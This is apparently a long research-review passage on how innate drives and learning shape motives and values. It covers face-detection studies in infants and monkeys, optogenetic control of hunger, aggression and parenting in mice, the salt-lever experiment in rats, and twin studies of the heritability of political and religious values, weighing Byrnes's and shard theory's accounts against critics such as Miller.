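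Morton and Johnson's evidence included experiments in which newborns turned their heads and eyes further to follow a drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. This tendency fades in the second month, which they took as a sign that the cortex was beginning to take over. They also drew on studies showing that damage to one part of a chick's forebrain stops it from learning what a particular object looks like but doesn't remove its preference for things shaped like a hen.

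Turner and Byrnes need an innate detector like CONSPEC, but other explanations fit the newborn evidence. Francesca Simion and her colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half, even if they look nothing like faces, so a general visual bias might explain the preference for faces. Newborns may also process faces partly in the cortex. In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies up to four days old. A face-like pattern produced a distinctive response that seemed to come partly from the cortex. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cortex has no information about faces at birth, unless babies learn very quickly, but it doesn't show that the cortex was directing the babies' gaze.

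The monkey experiments controlled experience much more strictly. Yoichi Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant monkeys with human carers who wore masks. After six months to two years, the monkeys saw photographs of faces for the first time. They looked longer at human and monkey faces than at other objects, and could tell individual faces apart. Sugita then let them see either human or monkey faces for a month. They became selective for the kind they had seen, and had trouble telling faces of the other kind apart.

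*Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) reports a very different result in three monkeys whose carers wore welding masks so that the monkeys wouldn't see faces. Monkeys normally develop patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. Brain scans showed that these three hadn't, although they had normal visual maps and regions for other categories. They also didn't look preferentially at faces, but looked a lot at hands, which had fed and handled them.

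The missing patches support Byrnes's view of the cortex, because an inherited face region should have developed on schedule. The monkeys' lack of interest in faces is a problem for CONSPEC. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that a young monkey looks at whatever matters in its surroundings, and that the cortex develops specialized regions for what it sees most. Innate rewards for food and comfort could be enough to teach a monkey to look at faces without a face detector.

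Sugita's results suggest the opposite on both questions. The monkeys' preference for faces supports an innate detector, but a crude detector wouldn't enable them to tell one face from another. Their ability to do so could mean that the cortex has some inherited skill with faces. Or a cortex that has learned to distinguish many other objects may be able to distinguish faces too, without special preparation.

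The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. They used different tests, and too few animals to settle the matter. If the newborn bias normally fades, as it seems to in human babies, Arcaro's monkeys might have had it and lost it before their tests. But then Sugita's monkeys should have lost it too, since some had gone without seeing faces for two years.

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2024) later looked for the detector itself in *Short-latency preference for faces in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*. They recorded from the superior colliculus of adult monkeys, the brainstem region where Byrnes would expect to find innate visual detectors. Neurons there responded more strongly to faces than to other objects within 40 milliseconds, before the face patches in the cortex do. The researchers could tell faces from other objects about 80% of the time using the neurons' combined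 activity.

When the researchers temporarily shut down the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, the neurons in the superior colliculus almost stopped responding to images of any kind. Their preference for faces therefore depended on signals that had passed through the visual cortex, even though its speed looks like evidence for an independent detector. That dependence is a problem for Byrnes's claim that the steering subsystem needs its own visual processing.

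Byrnes could reply that the early visual areas are laid out like a map of the retina, so their signals may be predictable enough for an innate circuit to use. The superior colliculus might also need the cortex for a general boost to its activity, rather than for information about faces. And the monkeys were adults, so their brainstems may have come to depend on the cortex since birth. Any of these replies would preserve the idea of an innate face detector, but the first would weaken the claim that the detector needs separate visual processing.

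The result may not apply to the mouse's response to an expanding dark shape, because most of the nerve cells that carry signals out of a mouse's eye connect to the superior colliculus, compared with about a tenth in monkeys. A more direct test in primates would be to record from the superior colliculus of newborn monkeys that had never seen a face, with and without signals from the visual cortex.

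## Switching single drives on and off

Removing the cortex changes many things about an animal at once, so researchers learn little about any one drive from lesion studies. They can now control a single kind of neuron in an otherwise intact brain. In optogenetics, they use a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the chosen neurons and implant an optical fibre nearby. When they send light down the fibre, those neurons fire, or stop firing if a different protein is used, while neighbouring neurons continue as before.

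If the hypothalamus supplies innate drives, switching on the right few cells there should give an animal a complete motive it never learned.

### Hunger

AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus, become more active when an animal goes without food. Scott Sternson's group made these neurons light-sensitive in well-fed mice. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 of them made a mouse eat voraciously within minutes. The mice had no training and no earlier experience of the light, and they ate rather than drank. Over an hour they ate about 20 times as much as control mice, according to AOCS's *How to control eating behavior* (2011). Activating a neighbouring kind of neuron for a day cut food intake by nearly 40%.

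Later recordings made this result puzzling, because a hungry mouse's AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds of it seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite. If the neurons had to stay active during a meal to drive it, they could hardly do so. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested whether activity before the meal is enough. They used light to stimulate the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned it off and let the mice eat. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast, and every mouse did so on its first trial. Even one minute of light raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Most of the effect remained after a half-hour wait between the light and the food.

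The stimulation also made mice work for food. Chen and colleagues had taught the mice to press a lever for food pellets. After an hour of light, the mice pressed it 223 times on average, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing. The stimulation motivated them to use a skill they had learned.

Thirst followed a different rule. Stimulating thirst neurons while water was available produced about 508 licks, compared with 3 in controls, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. Hunger and thirst look like versions of the same drive, so the difference is an example of the arbitrary rules that Byrnes calls business logic.

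The light probably drives these cells harder than real hunger does. In comments published with *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, reviewers noted that most such experiments use 20 pulses a second, while AgRP neurons naturally fire about 1.4 times a second in the morning and 7.6 times later in the day. The basic effect also appeared at 10 pulses a second. These experiments show that the neurons can produce something very like hunger, but are poor evidence of how strongly the neurons normally act.

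### Attack

Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make cats, rats, chickens and monkeys attack, as the review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes. But an electric current also activates nerve fibres that pass through the area, so these experiments couldn't show which cells caused the attacks. In mice, electrical stimulation didn't produce attacks.

In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) used light to stimulate a tiny region in the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (the VMHvl). Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of 16 did so within four or five seconds of the light coming on. When a mouse was alone, the light had no obvious effect except a little extra exploring. Two of eight mice attacked an inflated glove, and six of eight attacked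 it when the researchers moved it.

Silencing the same region had the opposite effect. A quarter of the mice didn't attack an intruder at all, and the group as a whole took longer to start and fought for less time. Eight days later their aggression was back to its earlier level.

The effect of the light also depended on what the mouse was doing. Before a male had mounted a female, the light made him attack her in more than 80% of trials. During intercourse, light of the same brightness often failed, although light four times as bright made five of seven males attack. After ejaculation, the original brightness worked again. Mating evidently suppressed the attack neurons, and recordings supported this. Of 18 neurons that became active only with males, 14 fired below their resting rate when the mouse was with a female.

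A 2025 study gives an example similar to the glove. The videos published with *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* show male mice mounting a female, and also a ball, when researchers stimulate certain neurons in another part of the hypothalamus. These experiments show that the motive can exist without its proper object, but not which objects would trigger it naturally, because strong artificial stimulation may overwhelm the checks that normally stop a mouse from attacking a glove or mounting a ball. The glove result therefore doesn't establish that the innate cue for a rival is "something that moves".

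A single cell type can also serve more than one drive. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* summarizes work on the VMHvl neurons that carry a particular oestrogen receptor. Weak stimulation of these neurons made males mount, stronger stimulation made them mount and attack, and the strongest made them only attack. So the thousands of cell types in the atlases needn't correspond to thousands of separate drives.

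### Parental care

A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks pups. After mating he starts to care for them, but only when his own pups are due. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, tested males at different times after mating. Those tested within the first 12 days still attacked pups. By days 17 to 20, just before the birth, none attacked and half cared for the pups. By days 25 to 27 all of them did. A male doesn't need to understand that mating leads to birth, because an inborn mechanism can time the change in his behaviour.

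Wu and colleagues found that parenting activated many neurons that make galanin, a signalling molecule, in the medial preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus. They made these neurons light-sensitive in males that had never mated, and turned on the light whenever a male's snout touched a pup. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials, and often groomed the pups. Without the light, the same males attacked in 18 of 19 trials.

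The neurons are also necessary for normal parental care. Three weeks after mating, 14% of males that had lost more than half of them cared for pups, compared with 75% of controls. Virgin females normally look after pups, but many with a similar loss stopped, and some attacked the pups. No nursing mother or mated male with a heavy loss attacked pups, which suggests that mating suppresses attacks in a way that doesn't depend on these neurons.

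Galanin doesn't mark a single type of "parenting cell", though. Only a third to two fifths of the neurons that parenting activated made galanin, and destroying the galanin neurons also reduced mating. The Scientist reported in 2018 that the Harvard group had since identified separate pools of parenting neurons, each of which directs a particular activity. In mice, then, the seemingly single disposition to care for the young is made up of several parts.

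### Being alone

In 2025 Ding Liu and colleagues, from the same Harvard laboratory, reported that mice regulate company somewhat as they regulate food. After time alone, a mouse interacts more than usual when its companions return, much as a hungry animal eats more. They found one group of neurons in the preoptic hypothalamus that was active while a mouse was isolated and another that became active at reunion. Changing the activity of these neurons changed how much the mice sought company. The two groups connect directly to each other and also to regions involved in reward and bodily needs.

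The mice needed touch to be satisfied, and seeing, hearing and smelling other mice across a barrier wasn't enough. A genome could easily specify a rule as simple as "seek contact until something touches you", since signals from the skin arrive by predictable routes.

Chen and Macosko list "the experience of social isolation" among the things researchers can produce in rodents by stimulating particular cells, along with thirst, itch and nausea. "Experience" goes a bit further than the evidence, because experimenters can observe what a mouse seeks or avoids but not whether it feels lonely. Still, this case is the closest to a human social motive, and it makes the claim that some of the social drives in Byrnes's theory exist more plausible.

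### A shadow overhead

Each case so far concerns a drive. The mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape also tests whether innate knowledge is narrow.

Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed in 2013 that laboratory mice ran for shelter or froze when a dark disc expanded on a screen above them. Discs that shrank, or that were brighter than the background, had much less effect. In 2018 Dominic Evans and colleagues worked out a large part of the circuit. Neurons in the superior colliculus become more active as the shape becomes more threatening, and they send signals to the periaqueductal grey, another part of the midbrain, whose neurons start the escape. The connection is weak, so only strong or sustained activity passes through it, which sets a threshold for fleeing. Without the connection, the mice didn't flee.

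Experience does affect this reaction. Mice run toward a shelter they remember, even if they can't see it. Stephen Lenzi and colleagues reported in 2022 that mice could also learn that the shape was harmless and then ignore it for weeks, while still fleeing from a frightening sound. So an old, experienced mouse doesn't necessarily respond as a young one does.

But learning to ignore a cue is different from understanding it better. None of these experiments suggests that the detector comes to distinguish a hawk from a pigeon, or to respond to a hawk's empty nest. A mouse could learn to fear the nest, but it would need other circuits to recognize the nest. This innate knowledge is about as narrow as hunger, as we would expect if the brain's main division is between the innate and the learned.

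### Innate responses that pass through learning regions

The innate circuits described so far are in the hypothalamus and midbrain, where Byrnes would expect them. But two studies from 2014 and 2015 found innate responses in regions that, on his account, should be useless until they learn.

Mice avoid a chemical from fox droppings even if they have never met a fox, and they approach certain other smells without training. In 2014 Cory Root and colleagues studied the cortical amygdala, which receives signals from the nose. It is a cortex-like region, so it should belong to the learning subsystem, but innate attraction and avoidance both depended on it. The researchers made the neurons there that had responded to an odour sensitive to light. When they later switched those neurons on with no odour present, the mice reacted as they would have to the smell.

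Yueqing Peng and colleagues did something similar with taste in 2015. The taste area of a mouse's cortex has one patch that responds to sweetness and another to bitterness. Stimulating the sweet patch attracted mice and made them lick plain water more, while stimulating the bitter patch repelled them and stopped even thirsty mice from drinking. The stimulation had the same effects in mice that had never tasted anything sweet or bitter, so the effects don't depend on having learned to associate activity in the sweet patch with good food.

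A better defence is that these regions only relay the signal. The nose's connections to the cortical amygdala follow nearly the same pattern in every mouse, and the two taste patches are in predictable places. Evolution could therefore have connected them to attraction and avoidance without either region having to learn. Taste also has a separate innate route, since rats with only a brainstem still accept sugar and reject quinine. The cortex might normally use its own route for learning, with the innate connection as a supplement.

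The relay defence is plausible, but a signal that keeps a young mouse away from foxes is useful however little processing it received on the way, so a region that supplies it before any learning doesn't learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense. He could move the cortical amygdala into the steering subsystem, as he moved parts of the pallidum in 2024. Moving the taste cortex would be much harder, because he says the whole cortex learns from scratch. And if he moves the border whenever someone finds an innate response on the wrong side, the anatomical claim no longer yields predictions.

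These findings weaken the wider proposal less. A few smells and two basic tastes are the sort of cue that a genome can specify, and the responses to them are narrow wherever in the brain they occur. The studies suggest that the line between innate and learned doesn't follow the boundaries of brain regions as neatly as Byrnes's account implies, but they give no reason to think that the genome can also locate a learned concept such as debt in a person's cortex.

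### The salt experiment

All these experiments leave out the step that matters most for human values, in which an innate drive acts on something the animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, isolated that step by giving rats a need they had never had before. Byrnes bases his case for many separate predictors on this experiment.

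Rats won't normally drink a solution about three times as salty as seawater, so the researchers delivered it through a tube into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound and stayed for eight seconds, and then the salt solution arrived whatever the rat did. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came out before sugar water in the same way, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

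One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without giving any salt or sugar. Until then, the rats had always found the salt solution disgusting. Yet when the salt lever first appeared, they went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the salt lever's location before the lever came out. Most rats also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when something tastes good.

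The rats treated the sugar lever and the meaningless lever as before, so the drugs hadn't just made them more excitable. When the researchers gave them the salt later that day, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoying it as they ever had before. Several days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction, although the rats hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

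The behavioural result came from only 12 rats, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it. It also fits older experiments. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the 2009 paper that supplied the theory behind this study, describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When they later became short of salt, they drank the bitter or sour liquid on its own. The new experiment showed that the change can go from strong disgust to strong attraction.

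### Why simple reward learning fails

A learner that stores only a value for each situation would still have avoided the lever when it appeared after the injections, as the rat did the day before. Suppose the salty taste counts as −10, and the rat updates the lever's value by the temporal-difference rule with a learning rate of 0.5, as the child did with the cake. After 50 pairings the lever is worth almost exactly −10. The injections don't change that value, because the rule changes a value only when what happens differs from the prediction.

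More appearances without salt wouldn't help much. The rat expects −10 and gets 0, so the value rises to −5, then to −2.5, and approaches zero without ever becoming positive. If the researchers had given salt and it now counted as +10, one taste would have raised the value from −10 to 0, and a second to +5. A rat that learned this way would need to taste the salt twice before it had any reason to approach.

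Making the reward depend on the state of the body explains why salt tastes good to a rat that needs it. But this alone doesn't solve the problem, because these rats hadn't yet received the new reward when they were tested, so it couldn't have updated the lever's value.

The rats' behaviour makes sense if they had learned what the lever predicted as well as how bad it was. As a simplified formula,

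attraction of the lever = predicted saltiness × present worth of salt.

Training sets the first number, which might be 1 for a lever that always comes before salt. An innate circuit sets the second according to the body's needs, perhaps −10 in a normal rat and +10 in one short of salt. The lever's attraction then changes from −10 to +10 as soon as the need arises, with no further learning, and changes back when the need passes.

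Robinson and Berridge use a slightly different formula, which adds a term for the brain's current state to the value the rat has learned. Their explanation still depends on the rat remembering the taste of salt. Without that memory, a general increase in motivation would have made the other levers more attractive too.

This is the arrangement that Byrnes proposes for human motives. The innate rule is about salt and never has to refer to levers.

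The experiment doesn't show where in the brain the rule is. Robinson and Berridge looked in other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. The combination of the lever and the salt shortage produced the largest increase, about 1,700%, in part of the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens belongs to the striatum, which is in Byrnes's learning subsystem. He puts the rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem because his theory requires all such rules to be there. The Fos results are compatible with that, since a signal from either area could have activated the accumbens, but they don't confirm it.

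### When rats have to taste first

Other experiments seem to show that rats can't do this. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) describes a series by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, disconnected both devices, and counted how often the rats tried each one. The rats used the lever no more than the chain, though thirst should have made them prefer the lever.

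A separate group of rats had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever. In the same test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. So a rat apparently has to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it relieves thirst. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

| | Salt experiment | Sugar-water experiment |
|---|---|---|
| State during training | Normal salt level | Hungry |
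| State during the test | Short of salt for the first time | Thirsty |
| What came before the taste | A lever appeared, and salt arrived by itself | The rat pressed a lever, walked to the dispenser and opened a flap |
| Did behaviour change without a new taste? | Yes | Only in rats that had already drunk it while thirsty |

Robinson and Berridge explain the difference by the kind of learning involved. In their experiment, a distinctive object signalled the salt, and the object itself became attractive. In the other experiment, the rats had to choose an action according to how good its result had been, and they could rely only on a memory from when they were hungry.

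Byrnes thinks this distinction is less important to the rats' behavior than to experimenters, and explains the results by timing instead. He proposes that the learned predictor of overall valence can respond to outcomes many steps away, while the predictors of particular bodily events, such as a salty taste, mostly respond to what is about to happen. When the salt lever appeared, salt was only seconds away, so the salt predictor responded, and an innate circuit in the salt-deprived rat treated its signal as good. When a thirsty rat considered pressing the other lever, the drink was still several actions away, so only the overall predictor responded, and it had learned its estimate when the rat was hungry.

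On this account, the thirsty rat's cortex predicts sugar water, and its steering subsystem has a rule that drinking is good for thirst, but the prediction doesn't reach the rule in time to affect the choice.

The best evidence for this comes from an incidental feature of an experiment's design. To get food, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap, and Balleine noticed in 1992 that the two actions gave different results. Rats trained hungry and tested full still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap was also an action, so Robinson and Berridge's distinction doesn't easily explain why it changed immediately with hunger. The flap may have smelled of food, but a more careful study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered more when an action's result was distant than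 when it was immediate.

Dickinson once experienced a version of the experiment himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off happily to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

### Does the reconciliation work?

An experiment from 1983 looks like a counterexample. Dickinson and a colleague put salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest it was the other way round. When the researchers later made the rats short of salt, the rats pressed the lever more, even though they had never tasted salt in that state and reaching the water had always taken several steps.

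But both groups pressed equally often, including the rats whose lever had only ever led to plain water, so expecting salt from the lever can't be why they pressed it. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself, where they had often tasted salt, triggered the salt predictor and made whatever they thought of doing seem worthwhile. The lever was an obvious thing to try. His explanation fits this odd result well, but he came up with it long after the experiment.

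Byrnes says salt and thirst may instead just follow different rules, as hunger and thirst do in the optogenetic experiments. Rats may also have more relevant experience before a test than researchers realize. When another team used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats pressed for it immediately, perhaps because it tasted enough like the plain water they had always drunk when thirsty. Similarly, the salt rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point and learned then that salty food was good. Byrnes doesn't think this is the main explanation, but he says it is worth checking.

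In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After gagging, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy at the idea of watermelon, so at least in humans some bodily predictions must reach further than the theory allowed. The theory is Byrnes's second explanation of the salt experiment, and he now describes the first, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as full of mistakes. The new explanation suggests a simple test. The longer the gap between the salt lever and the salt during training, the less a sudden need for salt should affect how the rats treat the lever. But if Robinson and Berridge are right that an attractive object is what matters, the lever should keep attracting the rats for as long as they associate it with salt.

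### From salt to justice

For basic drives, these experiments are among the most convincing in behavioural neuroscience. Researchers can start and stop a motive by changing the activity of a few cells, often on the first attempt. The salt experiment also shows that a drive can change how an animal responds to a learned cue without the animal experiencing the outcome again.

How far this extends to what people care about is much less clear. Innate senses could detect every outcome in these experiments, such as food, touch or a taste of salt, but they can't detect fairness. Byrnes's account of compassion relies instead on bodily reactions to thoughts about other people. Those reactions require bodily predictors that respond to quite abstract ideas, and he thinks the predictors in rats can barely connect a lever with a drink a few steps away. In a 2026 correction he describes human predictors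 as more capable, but his evidence is one man's reaction to watermelon.

There is a little direct evidence from people. Chen and Macosko mention patients who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These individual case reports show that activity deep in the brain can produce complex social feelings in an adult. They can't show how much of the shame was innate, because the patients had spent decades learning what to be ashamed of.

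The incentive-learning experiments may be a closer model of ordinary human values than the salt experiment is. The thirsty rats still acted on an estimate they had formed when they were hungry. If long-term human concerns depend on the same kind of estimate, they could persist long after the drives that shaped them no longer support them, at least until a new experience corrects them.

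## What twin studies show about values

Twin studies can help show how people come to hold political and religious values, which experiments on rats can't. They have produced the strongest objection to the view that people learn most of what they value. Identical twins agree about politics, religion and what matters in life more than fraternal twins do. If these values came only from experience, it is hard to see why sharing more genes would make two people more likely to agree.

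### How to estimate heritability

Identical twins develop from a single fertilized egg and have nearly identical DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. So if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes probably explain the extra similarity.

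Researchers use this comparison to divide the variation between people into three parts. Heritability, written h², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², is everything other than genes that makes twins alike, such as their parents' income. The unshared environment, e², is everything that makes even identical twins differ, including errors of measurement. In the simplest model,

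r_MZ = h² + c²

r_DZ = ½h² + c²

where r_MZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and r_DZ is the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of h², so doubling the difference gives Falconer's formula, named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

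h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) reports twin correlations from an earlier German study of right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, order and established customs. After correction for measurement error, the correlation was 0.88 in identical twins and 0.60 in fraternal twins. The formula gives a heritability of 2 × (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.56. The shared environment accounts for 0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32 of the variation, and the unshared environment accounts for the remaining 0.12.

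The formula can underestimate or overestimate heritability. The twins' parents in that study had similar attitudes, with a correlation of 0.45. If people tend to marry those with similar genes for authoritarianism, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant variants. If they shared 60%, the gap of 0.28 between the two correlations would equal 0.4h² instead of 0.5h², and heritability would be 0.70. But identical twins may also have more similar friends and experiences than fraternal twins, which would make heritability look too high. Studying twins who grew up apart avoids much of this second problem. A Minnesota study of such twins estimated the heritability of conservatism at 0.56, according to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*.

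Single estimates can also be unreliable. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, the earlier German study found correlations of 0.66 for identical twins and 0.62 for fraternal twins, which give a heritability of 0.08. But in new data from 1,440 families, Kandler and colleagues found that genes explained about as much of the variation in social dominance as in authoritarianism.

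### Values, politics and religion

Much of the research on personal values uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which contrasts concern for others with concern for one's own success, and openness to change with attachment to tradition and security. In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of such values. In most of the studies, identical twins had more similar values than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, which leaves out the weakest results. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and the unshared environment contributed to every value.

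In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to sort 20 cartoons by how important each was to them. Each cartoon showed a child doing something, such as helping others. Genes already explained some of the differences between the children in three of the four groups of values.

| Value or attitude | Age | Heritability | Reported by |
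|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 7 | 29% | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
| Own success and power | 7 | 47% | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
| Tradition and security | 7 | 31% | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
| Openness to change | 7 | None found | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
| Religious values | Adolescence | 29% | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
| Religious values | Young adulthood | 41% | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
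| Authoritarianism | Mixed | 30–50% | Kandler and colleagues |
| Social dominance | Mixed | About 30% | Kandler and colleagues |
| Conservatism | Adulthood | 45–65% | *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* |

The figures for religious values come from a study that followed the same people over time. As the heritability of these values rose, the influence of the shared environment fell from 44% to 37%. Genetic influence on conservatism changes more sharply with age. Lindon Eaves and colleagues found no sign of it before age 20, but clear signs afterwards. People may express their inherited tendencies more once they leave home.

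The newest evidence doesn't fit this pattern. Kandler and colleagues compared German twins with average ages of 15, 21 and 27, and had predicted that genes would matter more in the older groups. They found no significant increase for either attitude. Experiences that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings had more influence on authoritarianism in the older groups, perhaps because the twins had the same friends or talked about politics together. The study used only four questions for each attitude and, as the researchers acknowledge, could have missed moderate changes. Even so, rising heritability is much better established for intelligence. A combined analysis of 11,000 twin pairs, described in *From observational to dynamic genetics*, found that the heritability of intelligence increased from 41% in childhood to 55% in adolescence and 66% in young adulthood.

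### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings like these against shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how adult values develop from crude innate rewards. Miller called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory. He pointed out that even the behaviourists of the 1920s accepted a few innate rewards, so accepting some doesn't make a theory realistic about human nature.

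Miller's main evidence was that nearly every human trait that researchers can measure reliably is heritable. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits put average heritability at 49%, with little influence from the shared family environment. Abstract political, religious and moral values follow the same pattern. Miller also argued that if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but it often rises. Genetic differences also affect the structure of both the cortex and the regions below it.

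Miller also rejected Turner's argument that the genome can't locate a learned concept such as death. He argued that it doesn't need to, because natural selection keeps the variants that happen to build better hearts even though the genome has no access to the finished heart. In his view, selection could favor a fear of death in the same way, however complicated the path from genes to brain.

The criticism surprised Pope, who had assumed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. According to Pope, shard theory is about how genes influence values, and it makes no particular prediction about heritability except that extreme genetic determinism is false.

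### How a learned value can be heritable

Turner answered an earlier version of the objection with the example of mathematics. Mathematical skill is heritable, yet nobody thinks the genome contains algebra. Genes could affect how well someone learns mathematics by changing the settings of the brain areas that person ends up using for it. *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it* makes the same general point about academic performance, which is highly heritable where schooling is adequate, even though students have to learn everything on the exam.

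For example, suppose people's enthusiasm for rock climbing is the sum of an inherited appetite for thrills and the effect of their experiences, and each contributes 5 units of variance. Heritability is then 5/(5 + 5), or 50%, even though no gene is specific to climbing. If every school starts teaching climbing, people's experiences might become more alike and contribute only 1 unit. Heritability would rise to 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, without any change in people's genes. If the lessons also raise everyone's enthusiasm by the same amount, the average goes up but heritability stays at 83%.

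Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a particular group is due to genetic differences, not how much of the trait is innate. The genome builds two hands in nearly everyone, but the heritability of having two hands is low because people with fewer have often lost one in an accident. Similarly, an innate drive that everyone had to the same degree would have no heritability.

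Byrnes thinks that differences in innate drives explain much of the heritability of values. He imagines Alice, whose drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who never heard them as a child. By adulthood, she has probably heard them from other people and found them convincing. On this account, heritability can rise with age because people need time to find the ways of life that suit their drives. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of drive would make authoritarianism attractive.

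People's surroundings partly reflect their genes as well, so genes can affect values through the experiences people learn from. Measures of parenting, social support and life events are about 25% heritable on average, according to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*. A sociable person, for example, makes more friends and so hears more opinions, and a twin study would count some of the resulting differences in values as genetic.

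This would explain why political views are more heritable in people who know more about politics. Kalmoe and Johnson (2021), in *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication*, found that conservatism was 74% heritable in the best-informed fifth of a Minnesota sample but only 29% in the less informed half. A tendency to favour one side can't have much effect on someone who doesn't know what the sides stand for. Another possible explanation is that people who know little about politics answer more randomly, which makes all twins look less alike.

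### What DNA adds

Researchers can now look for these effects directly in DNA. They combine thousands of small genetic differences into a polygenic index, a score that predicts a trait from a person's genome. But strangers with different scores also tend to differ in ancestry and upbringing, so comparing them may reveal little about what the genes do. Comparing siblings is safer because they grow up in the same family, and chance determines which of a parent's variants each child inherits. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, note that associations typically shrink by more than half in sibling comparisons, and their simulations suggest that some bias remains.

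The political scientist Rafael Ahlskog used this method on Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. As Petrova (2026) reports in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right*, Ahlskog compared twins' opinions on tax, welfare and regulation with an index for cognitive performance. Overall, the index had almost no effect. But the higher-scoring twin tended to be further left in poorer families and further right in affluent ones. Ahlskog thinks the higher-scoring twins were better at working out which policies would benefit their class.

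If that is right, genes can affect a political opinion without specifying it, because the same genes can lead to opposite opinions depending on what a person learns about their place in society. Ahlskog found no such reversal for social issues such as immigration and criminal justice, where a higher score went with less conservative views in every class. The study covers one country and a generation that grew up with strong class politics, so its results may not hold elsewhere.

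Genes also don't seem to produce the familiar division between left and right. *It's the end of ideology as we know it* compared how genes and social influences group people's attitudes. Social influences produced the usual packages of liberal and conservative opinions, but genetic influences combined liberal attitudes to sex and reproduction with conservative attitudes to punishment, defence and immigration. This supports Millidge's suggestion that people learn from their culture which causes belong together, but also suggests they don't start out equally receptive to every cause.

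### Which of Miller's points survive

The heritability figures are compatible with learning from scratch. They show that genes affect people's values, which Pope, Turner and Byrnes all accept, but genes could do this in several ways. Heritable differences in the cortex are also compatible with learning from scratch, because they could be differences in large-scale wiring or in how an area learns.

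Miller's comparison with the heart fails for a similar reason. Natural selection can favour people who avoid death, but that leaves open how their brains develop. A heart grows in a predictable place, guided by chemical signals that the genome can use, whereas children have to learn the concept of death. In the discussion that followed, Miller gave the example of jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them. Selection has protected these spiders by equipping them to detect a visible cue, without any concept of death.

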